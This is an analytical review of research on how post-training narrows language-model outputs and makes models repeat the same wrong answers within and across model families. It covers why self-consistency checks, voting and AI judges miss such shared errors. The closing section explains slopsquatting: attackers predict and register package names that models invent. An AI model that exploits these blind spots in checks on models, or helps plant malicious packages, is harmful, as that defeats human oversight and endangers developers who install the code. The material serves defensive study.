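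They then added one more example per topic and trained again. When the example used the image the model already used most, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth-ranked image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. When it used something implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and mostly kept using its previous top image.

SFT seems able to create a new preference when an example is repeated, though a single example seldom does. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can only amplify existing preferences, but in their own follow-up, the model learned the sandwich metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1% of their small training set. Commercial SFT sets contain millions of examples, so an error could easily occur many times in one.

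The researchers also looked for favourites in three base models without training them. Given a bare opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the models produced varied and often messy continuations. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the Llama model choose a river 87% of the time, and the Olmo and Qwen models a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Clichéd example metaphors had a similar effect. With less conventional examples, river and thief together fell to 29% of the answers, and the rest used 26 other images.

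A base model can therefore be as uniform as a tuned one when its prompt resembles the start of an assistant's reply. But the prompt and the training both influence which answer is most common. Llama's base model favoured a bridge as the image for language, while the fine-tuned version favoured a map. For nostalgia, no image made up even a third of any base model's answers. All this evidence comes from metaphors on five topics, and the results may differ for facts or package names.

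These tests also cast doubt on base models' diversity scores, because some of the variety is text that doesn't answer the question. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares base and finished models in eight families on solutions to climate change. It measures only the solutions extracted from each answer, so irrelevant text doesn't inflate the base models' scores. Karouzos and colleagues filtered for correctness on six tasks but not in the 15-task averages, so part of the 62-point loss at SFT is probably the model learning to stay on the subject.

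### Narrower than the base model, or narrower than people?

A model can lose most of its base model's variety and still vary more than people do. Skobelev and colleagues estimate how similar two of a model's answers to the same prompt are on average, then divide by the same quantity for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective options as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

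The study tested four small post-trained models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large opinion surveys, the models answered as members of given demographic groups. Three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Qwen3.5-4B was too uniform on the surveys and too varied in its code, so a single label for a model's diversity can be wrong for some tasks.

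The programming result may partly reflect the model's mistakes. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the model's programs only had to be valid Python. A model that fails in many different ways would look more varied than people on this test, just as wrong answers inflated the Olmo base model's score.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on human answers. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio came within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On code, all four models moved closer to the human level of variety, two of them by becoming less varied. Training on small amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio away from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started near 1 and rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back.

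They also prove that this must happen if training succeeds. The probability that two independent answers to a prompt match can differ between the model and humans by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence of the human distribution from the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow the outputs. Their diversity depends largely on the training data, which is more varied when thousands of people wrote the answers than when two models did.

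In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) study an extreme case of narrow training. They trained models to pick the same side every time on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one expressing an individualist value and the other a collectivist one. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

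All three methods made the models default to the trained side. With SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of one pass through the data, and the preference carried over to subjects left out of the training and to answers in the models' own words. The models also increasingly failed to answer from the opposite side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which option matched the instruction. Further training on identifying the matching option alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place.

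Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training data one-sided, so their experiment can't show how much each stage narrows a commercial model. It does show that SFT can produce a dominant default as readily as the preference methods if all its examples favor the same output. Preference tuning can produce one from less lopsided data. The formula for its optimum implies that a 60:40 split among raters is enough.

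### The share that belongs to preference tuning

As a rough estimate from the two stage-by-stage studies, preference tuning seems to remove between a tenth and somewhat more than a third of the diversity that SFT leaves. In the Olmo 3 figures from Karouzos and colleagues, DPO removed an average of about a tenth of that diversity in the Think route (4 percentage points of the base model's diversity) and 37% in the Instruct route (23 points). If we measure diversity as one minus similarity in the results of Fortier and colleagues, DPO removed 13% to 15% of what SFT left in Olmo 3 and about a third in Tulu 3.

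The estimates for Olmo 3 differ partly because the studies used different tasks. Fortier and colleagues used only open-ended requests, while Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced diversity most on summaries and code.

Preference tuning's true contribution could be larger. When either stage would have removed the same variety, the loss is attributed to the stage that came first, which was SFT in both model families. None of the 13 Olmo checkpoints had DPO applied directly to the base model, so there is no equivalent of the RL-Zero test for preference tuning. The SFT examples also came largely from post-trained models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI tuned with RLHF. Some of the narrowing that these studies attribute to SFT may therefore have originated in another model's preference tuning.

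The evidence also covers few developers and few methods. The Allen Institute for AI built both Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, and both recipes use DPO. GPT models judged at least some of Olmo's preference pairs, so the results are a poor test of human raters' taste for familiar text. Companies that train a reward model on human ratings and optimise hard against it could narrow outputs more than DPO did here, but outsiders can't measure this without the intermediate checkpoints.

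## Does a tuned model repeat the same wrong answer when asked again?

A loss of variety helps an attacker only if the answers that survive include mistakes, and the same mistakes each time. Liu measured part of this with the single-cluster rate, which for a tuned model on TruthfulQA's 790 questions was 40% by wording and 79% by embeddings. To see what training contributed, Liu compared small open models at different stages on the first 200 questions, using the wording rule:

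| Model | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Finished | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |
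| Llama 3.2 3B | Finished | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Finished | 1.0% | 7.87 |

Qwen's 28.5% is lower than the headline 40% because it covers only the first 200 of the 790 questions. The same model seems to have produced both figures. If so, its rate on the other 590 was about 44%, and the first 200 are not typical of the test.

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence is weak. In the Mistral family, the collapse rates of 1.5% and 4.0% represent only three and eight questions, and the average number of groups fell about as much at SFT as at DPO. In the Tulu 3 family, only one question collapsed, and the number of groups rose slightly in the stages after SFT. The effect is by far the largest in Qwen, but its developer has not released an SFT-only copy.

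Raising the sampling temperature doesn't help much. In a smaller test with 50 questions and five answers to each, all five answers fell into a single cluster for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3, 42% at 1.0 and still 38% at 1.5.

Answer length matters more. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens, and raising the cap to 200 cut Qwen's rate on 50 questions from 32% to 8%. Longer answers can differ more in wording, which the main rule counts as a difference in meaning. On the 200-question set, the finished Qwen model's rate was 6% to 9% when classifiers tested whether answers implied each other, 28.5% when answers were compared by wording, and about 72% when they were compared by embeddings. The classifiers separate answers that make the same claim with different details, while embeddings can group answers that disagree, so the true rate is probably between those two results.

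Liu compared base and finished models only by wording, so some of the gap between them, and some of the difference between model families, may be a matter of phrasing. Mistral 7B Instruct looks almost as varied as a base model by wording, but embeddings put all ten of its answers in one group on a third of questions, even with the 200-token cap. The short-answer figures are the relevant ones for an attacker, because a package name or web address is only a few tokens long.

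### Why repetition hides an error

Many tools for catching a model's mistakes assume that its answers will contradict each other when it lacks the information to answer correctly. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this. It groups several answers to the same question by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all agree score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 0.69, and ten different meanings score 2.30. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

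Researchers grade such a warning by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On questions where all ten answers agree, semantic entropy is always 0, so every comparison is a tie. The AUROC of 0.500 that Liu reports for these questions therefore follows from the definition, and the empirical finding is how many such questions there are.

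Token-level entropy does a little better because it uses the model's probabilities directly, so it doesn't depend on an alternative answer appearing in a sample. Suppose a model gives a wrong date with 97% probability. Ten samples will all agree about 74% of the time, and will then look as consistent as ten samples from a model that always gives the right date. The token probabilities for the date will still differ between the two models. Averaged over an answer, token-level entropy reached an AUROC of 0.603 on Liu's single-cluster questions. This is a weak signal, because a right answer still ranks as more doubtful than a wrong one in about four pairs out of ten. Some of this entropy remains after tuning. In the Mistral family, it fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO.

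*Too Consistent to Detect* separates errors that vary between samples from errors that a model repeats every time. Across four tuned models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations scored higher on repeated errors, at 0.69 to 0.86, but running them requires access to those activations. A user can't catch a repeated error by asking the same question five times.

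### How often the repeated answer is wrong

A single cluster may simply be a correct answer, and Liu does not report the single-cluster rate for wrong answers alone, but it can be estimated from the published figures. An AI judge marked 45% of answers wrong, the overall single-cluster rate was 40%, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.548 on all questions and 0.572 on those with more than one cluster. Based on these figures, the model gave ten matching answers on about 38% of the questions it got wrong and 42% of those it got right. Unanimous answers were therefore wrong about 43% of the time, compared with 45% for all answers. The judge was a small model that agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time, and its mistakes would make the rates for right and wrong answers look closer than they are.

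The base version of Qwen gave matching answers on only two of 200 questions, so it can't have repeated many errors in this strict sense. This is decent evidence that post-training concentrates mistakes, subject to the reservation about phrasing.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are well calibrated in meaning when they answer in a word or a sentence. When 70% of a base model's samples agree on an answer, it is right about 70% of the time. They argue that a base model that agreed with itself 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time could lower its training loss by becoming less confident, and that pretraining usually makes improvements that easy.

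Calibration limits how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. If a calibrated model gives one answer in 95% of samples, that answer is wrong on only about 5% of such questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks calibration, so this limit no longer holds. Reasoning step by step before answering also breaks it, even in base models.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods more directly by applying SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning to the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. The DPO pairs set a correct answer against a random wrong one or an empty string, so raters' tastes cannot explain the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned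 models are worse calibrated than base models whether or not the prompt uses the chat format, so the format is unlikely to be the cause.

The most direct evidence on repeated errors is in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which tested several model families on 22,267 factual questions. Three base models made between 18 and 92 confident errors each, while post-training pushed thousands of errors into the near-certain range. When the researchers drew ten new answers to each question behind the tuned models' confident errors, the models repeated the same invented name all ten times for 68.4% of the errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, so the tuned models' wrong answers varied barely more than their right ones.

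The 68.4% figure warrants caution because confident errors are the most likely to recur. The increase in the number of confident errors, from dozens per model to thousands overall, is more informative because it is probably too large for a change in the error rate to explain.

### Self-agreement as a sign of correctness

Developers often treat a model's agreement with itself as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, drawing 50 per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

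Agreement among a model's repeated answers predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It was least predictive for the model with the most consistent answers. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's majority answer was correct slightly less often (48% vs. 52%). When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 36% of the time for mini.

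Some of these errors also recurred when the prompt changed. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer. Ding notes that some of the answer keys may be wrong.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem, however, because with only three wrong options, two random wrong answers match a third of the time. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them, so part of the repetition came from favoring certain letters. On AIME, where a wrong answer could be almost any number, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 46%, and its confident errors often had no single stable value. An attacker trying to guess an invented name faces a task more like AIME than GPQA. Ding tested no base models and doesn't claim to know whether preference tuning caused the overconfidence.

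Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, looked only at batches in which the majority answer was wrong. They used a model's other batches to estimate which wrong answers it tends to give to each question, then simulated independent draws based on those tendencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the observed agreement. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

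An attacker can therefore learn what mistakes the open models will make later by sampling their answers to a question in advance. The shortfall on AIME suggests that GPT-4.1's most common wrong answer changed from one participant's setup to the next, perhaps because the prompts differed. If so, an attacker would have to guess how users word their requests.

### Do current frontier models still vary?

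Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be more likely to recur when the question is asked again. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that across nine tuned Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of fully repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. In the terms used earlier, the error rate e falls and the concentration s rises. Model size drives this trend, and tuning need not play a part.

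In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, asking each question six times. On average, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Even frontier models' errors vary between tries, but by very different amounts. The chance that a model fails three more times after failing once, calculated by dividing the chance of four failures in a row by the chance of one, is roughly 95% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 65% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 60% for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 50% for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Astra is also the most accurate of the 18, with 97.8% of answers correct.

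Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether a model that failed a question again gave the same wrong answer, but their results offer indirect evidence both ways. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. Anyone who knows the original can predict that mistake without sampling the model. But small changes to a question often removed the error. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had just one failing question out of four close variants, so a mistake that repeats every time with one wording could be absent with another.

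*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. Each question came with two versions of the documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The paper infers that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors, but differences in difficulty between questions can produce such ratios on their own. For example, a model with no stable false beliefs would have a ratio of about 8 if it guessed at random with a 50% error rate on a tenth of the questions and erred 2% of the time on the rest.

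### The test that would settle it

What an attacker needs to know is how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If p(w | wrong) is the share of a model's wrong answers that are the particular answer w, the chance of a match is

Σ p(w | wrong)²

summed over all wrong answers. This is the earlier formula for error agreement, applied to two answers from the same model. It lies between s² and s, where s is the share of the most common mistake. Given a set of samples, the estimate is the fraction of pairs of wrong answers that match. If six of ten answers are wrong, four of them identically, then 6 of the 15 pairs match, or 40%. Overall agreement won't do as a substitute because it also counts matching right answers, a confusion that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe for pairs of different models.

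A fair test has to compare the base and tuned models on questions that both get wrong about equally often. Otherwise, the average rate at which wrong answers match can rise just because tuning fixed some questions. Suppose half of a base model's errors are on questions where its wrong answers match 10% of the time, and half are on popular misconceptions where they match 60% of the time, for an average of 35%. If tuning fixes every question of the first kind and leaves the second untouched, the average rises to 60%, although wrong answers have not become more repetitive on any question. The test should also use the same temperature for both models and exclude base-model text that doesn't attempt an answer. Including the SFT copy would show how much of the change comes from preference tuning.

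Nobody appears to have published this comparison. It would need no new training because the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tulu 3 and Zephyr are public. The GSM8K answers that Karouzos and colleagues sampled from the Olmo 3 checkpoints would be a good place to start, because numerical answers can be compared without judging whether they mean the same thing.

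## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

An attack that exploits one model's repeated mistake works on other companies' models only if they make the same mistake. Most research on this uses multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers are easy to compare, and finds that models agree on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. This agreement is much less certain for names, addresses and code that models write freely.

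### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions, many with ten options. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Two models picking at random among nine wrong options would match one time in nine. Every pair matched more often than chance, by at least 2.97 standard deviations and by a median of 13.15.

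These figures show that the agreement is real, but it may still be small, because with enough questions even a slight excess over chance is many standard deviations. The median pair had about 4,600 shared errors, so 13 standard deviations is only about six percentage points above chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the size of the agreement directly. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other by Stanford's Helm project:

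| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than expected by chance. The Hugging Face questions also come from MMLU-Pro, yet the agreement is far higher than expected from Bradley's figures, possibly because this leaderboard records the option each model ranks highest, which removes the random variation in written answers.

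When two models on Hugging Face with different developers and architectures both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing an architecture raised that rate by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6.

Whether two models made the same mistakes on HELM depended more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points more often if they have the same developer.

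Newer models still share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 legal questions with four options each. On questions that some models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is probably not comparable with the 60% on Helm, because it may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. By that measure, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

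Manrique and colleagues also found that models resemble others of similar ability more than those from the same company. But they compared all answers, including correct ones, and accurate models agree largely because they are right.

### Why a vote or a second model may not help

If models made unrelated mistakes, developers could catch most of them by taking the majority answer from several models. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

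The vote among 15 models was almost ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. However, 15 models with the same average accuracy would reach about 98% by voting if their errors were independent, so the overlap between their errors considerably reduced the benefit of voting.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) separates the effect of shared errors from that of weak voters. Across all 455 three-model combinations from a pool of 15, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the best of the three models on easier questions and 10 points less on MMLU-Pro. Weaker models often outvoted a better one. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

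In that comparison, errors were more strongly correlated between repeated answers from one model (0.80) than between answers from different models (0.42). This measure counts two wrong answers to the same question as a shared error even if the answers differ.

Voting among models cannot correct an error that every model makes. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems on MATH-500, a mathematics test. These shared failures made up 5.2% of the problems, compared with the just over 2% expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

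Comparing models' errors only in pairs can miss cases where all the models are wrong together. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong together on none of the questions, an eighth of them or a quarter, depending on how their errors overlap.

The 5.2% may be too high, however. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is implausibly low for 2026 models on this test, so the automatic grader may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

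Choosing a second model from another company may also help less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, that overlap is 4%. A correlation of 0.36 raises the total overlap to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 still raises it to 8.2%.

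Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit across 15 open models when they read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' own yes-or-no answers, the overall joint acceptance rate was 13.3%, and the models' individual error rates alone accounted for 9.3 percentage points of it. Making either model more accurate would therefore have helped more than making their errors less alike.

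This result applies to true-or-false claims, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. When a question has hundreds of possible wrong answers, models can all fail on it without making the same mistake.

Shared errors also skew the grades that models give other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

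### Do open-ended answers converge too?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. Their main analysis covers 25 of the models. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when describing phone cases.

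The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%.

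The answers therefore concentrate heavily on one image, with many rarer alternatives. The two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and similar plots of Schaeffer and colleagues' own data captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. They tried 12 topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the groups "two visually prominent regions" of the plot, but still describes them as a dominant river cluster and a smaller weaver cluster.

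A more serious problem is that the original study used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, and those have an average similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same question score higher anyway, so Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence.

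Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. This is evidence of repetition within models. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The low end is about the level expected for different ideas, and only some pairs of models are clearly above it.

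Another measure suggests that models' answers overlap. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. If each model's answers were entirely distinctive, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models if the models' answers were indistinguishable. Nobody knows how many human writers would appear in a similar test. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

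A request for a metaphor has no wrong answer, so even strong convergence here would show only that models from different developers can favour the same output without being given a list of options.

### Why models agree on wrong answers

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. In Bradley's data, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer marked wrong on seven questions. Six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option.

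Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models seem to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and every model answers those questions correctly but is marked wrong. If two weak models are both genuinely wrong on another 20% of questions, the faulty keys account for about a tenth of their shared errors. If two strong models are both genuinely wrong on only another 2%, the faulty keys account for half. If each question has four options and the models agree on genuine errors only by chance, the weak pair would give the same answer on 39% of the questions both are marked wrong on, and the strong pair on 67%. This may explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement, but weaker models share far too many errors for faulty keys to explain most of their agreement.

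Models also make the same mistakes because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Several models can pick the same one without having learned the same false fact. Bradley gave GPT-4o the answer options for nine problems without the questions, and it still showed strong preferences across 1,200 attempts at each problem. In the Colombian test, when the correct answer was something like "none of the above", models tended to choose a specific option instead. This effect doesn't help an attacker who relies on models inventing a name, because the models then have no list of options to choose from.

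Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions makes them harder, but it isn't clear whether it makes models' errors more or less alike. Chen tested models on science questions from GPQA Diamond with and without the options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly, but without them, every model failed 10 of 79 questions. Luck explains part of the difference, since if 52 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Chen did not measure whether the models gave the same wrong answers without the options.

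Shared pretraining text may explain why models from different developers agree outside multiple-choice tests, since it can give them the same misconceptions and clichés. Fortier and colleagues argue that uniform answers probably come from pretraining, because prompting alone can produce them in base models, but their evidence is about repeated outputs, not shared errors.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can pass on errors directly. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, but found that the two models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Such close agreement suggests a common origin, but it can't show whether one model was trained on the other's outputs. Distillation also matters for attacks that transfer between models, covered in a later section.

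### Do tuned models agree more than base models?

Goel and colleagues do compare pairs of base models with pairs of tuned ones, but their study doesn't isolate preference tuning or error agreement. They use a similarity measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has k options, expected agreement is

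p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1)

If two models each answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy even between different developers' models, and it rose faster among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Goel and colleagues also report scores for models of similar size and accuracy:

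| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.011 | 0.058 |

The increase is consistent, but CAPA also counts agreement on right answers. If two models answer the same 70% of questions correctly and each pick at random among the three wrong options on the rest, CAPA is 0.58, even though their wrong answers match no more often than chance.

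CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two models always favour the same option on four-option questions, and that option is right half the time. If each model gives it a probability of 40% and splits the rest evenly among the other three, CAPA is only 0.04. If training raises that probability to 91% without changing any favourite, CAPA rises to 0.75. Post-training often makes models more confident, so the increase in the table might not mean that tuning gave the models new shared errors. An attacker could still benefit, because two models that already favour the same mistake will produce it together more often as their confidence in it rises.

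Preference tuning may not be necessary for the increase in similarity. The Mistral model's similarity to Falcon3 rose about as much as Llama's did, even though its developer describes its tuning as SFT without RLHF, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction datasets.

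The sampling study also found that tuning without RLHF can narrow outputs. Models had to choose among options in stated proportions, and their error was the amount of probability they misplaced, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning increased this error by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage of post-training, so preference tuning may add to an effect that begins with SFT.

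No study covered here compares how often the same models share errors with each other before tuning, after SFT, and after preference tuning. Kim and colleagues used data from both base and tuned models, and their measure excludes right answers and confidence, but their regression does not separate the two groups. Reanalysing the data with the groups separated would show whether tuned models share more wrong answers, but not which training stage was responsible.

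Comparing the names that different models invent would be a better test of what attackers need. *The Alignment Paradox* found that confident factual errors are most common on moderately or very obscure subjects. It counts errors for each model separately, so it doesn't show whether different model families invent the same names. Researchers have compared invented software package names across models and found that five models invented some of the same ones.

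## Can attackers register the package names that models invent?

Package names are a good test of what an attacker can gain from repeated errors. Models write them without choosing from a list, and each name has only one spelling, so two invented names either match or they don't.

Most software relies on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Public registries distribute them, mainly PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript, and a single command downloads whatever package is registered under a given name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

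If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, a programmer who tries to install it normally gets an error message. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes malicious code under the invented name, so the programmer installs the attacker's code.

### How often an invented name comes back

The first large study was *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It used 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers looked for install commands and asked the model that had written the code. Of the 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

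To test whether the models invented names at random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name, ten times each, on four of the models. The original name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. These figures imply that an invented name reappeared in between 46% and 57% of the later runs on average.

An attacker who sees a model invent a name therefore has a good chance of seeing it again from the same prompt. On the prompts where the name always came back, the attacker's chance of success, e × s in the earlier notation, is close to 100%. But the test repeated each prompt word for word, and real users phrase the same request in many ways. How often the model invents the same name when a request is reworded matters more to an attacker, and the test did not measure this.

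Many of the invented names come from the model's most likely tokens, not from chance in sampling. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, models invented names slightly more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary sampling and still invented 19.3% under greedy decoding.

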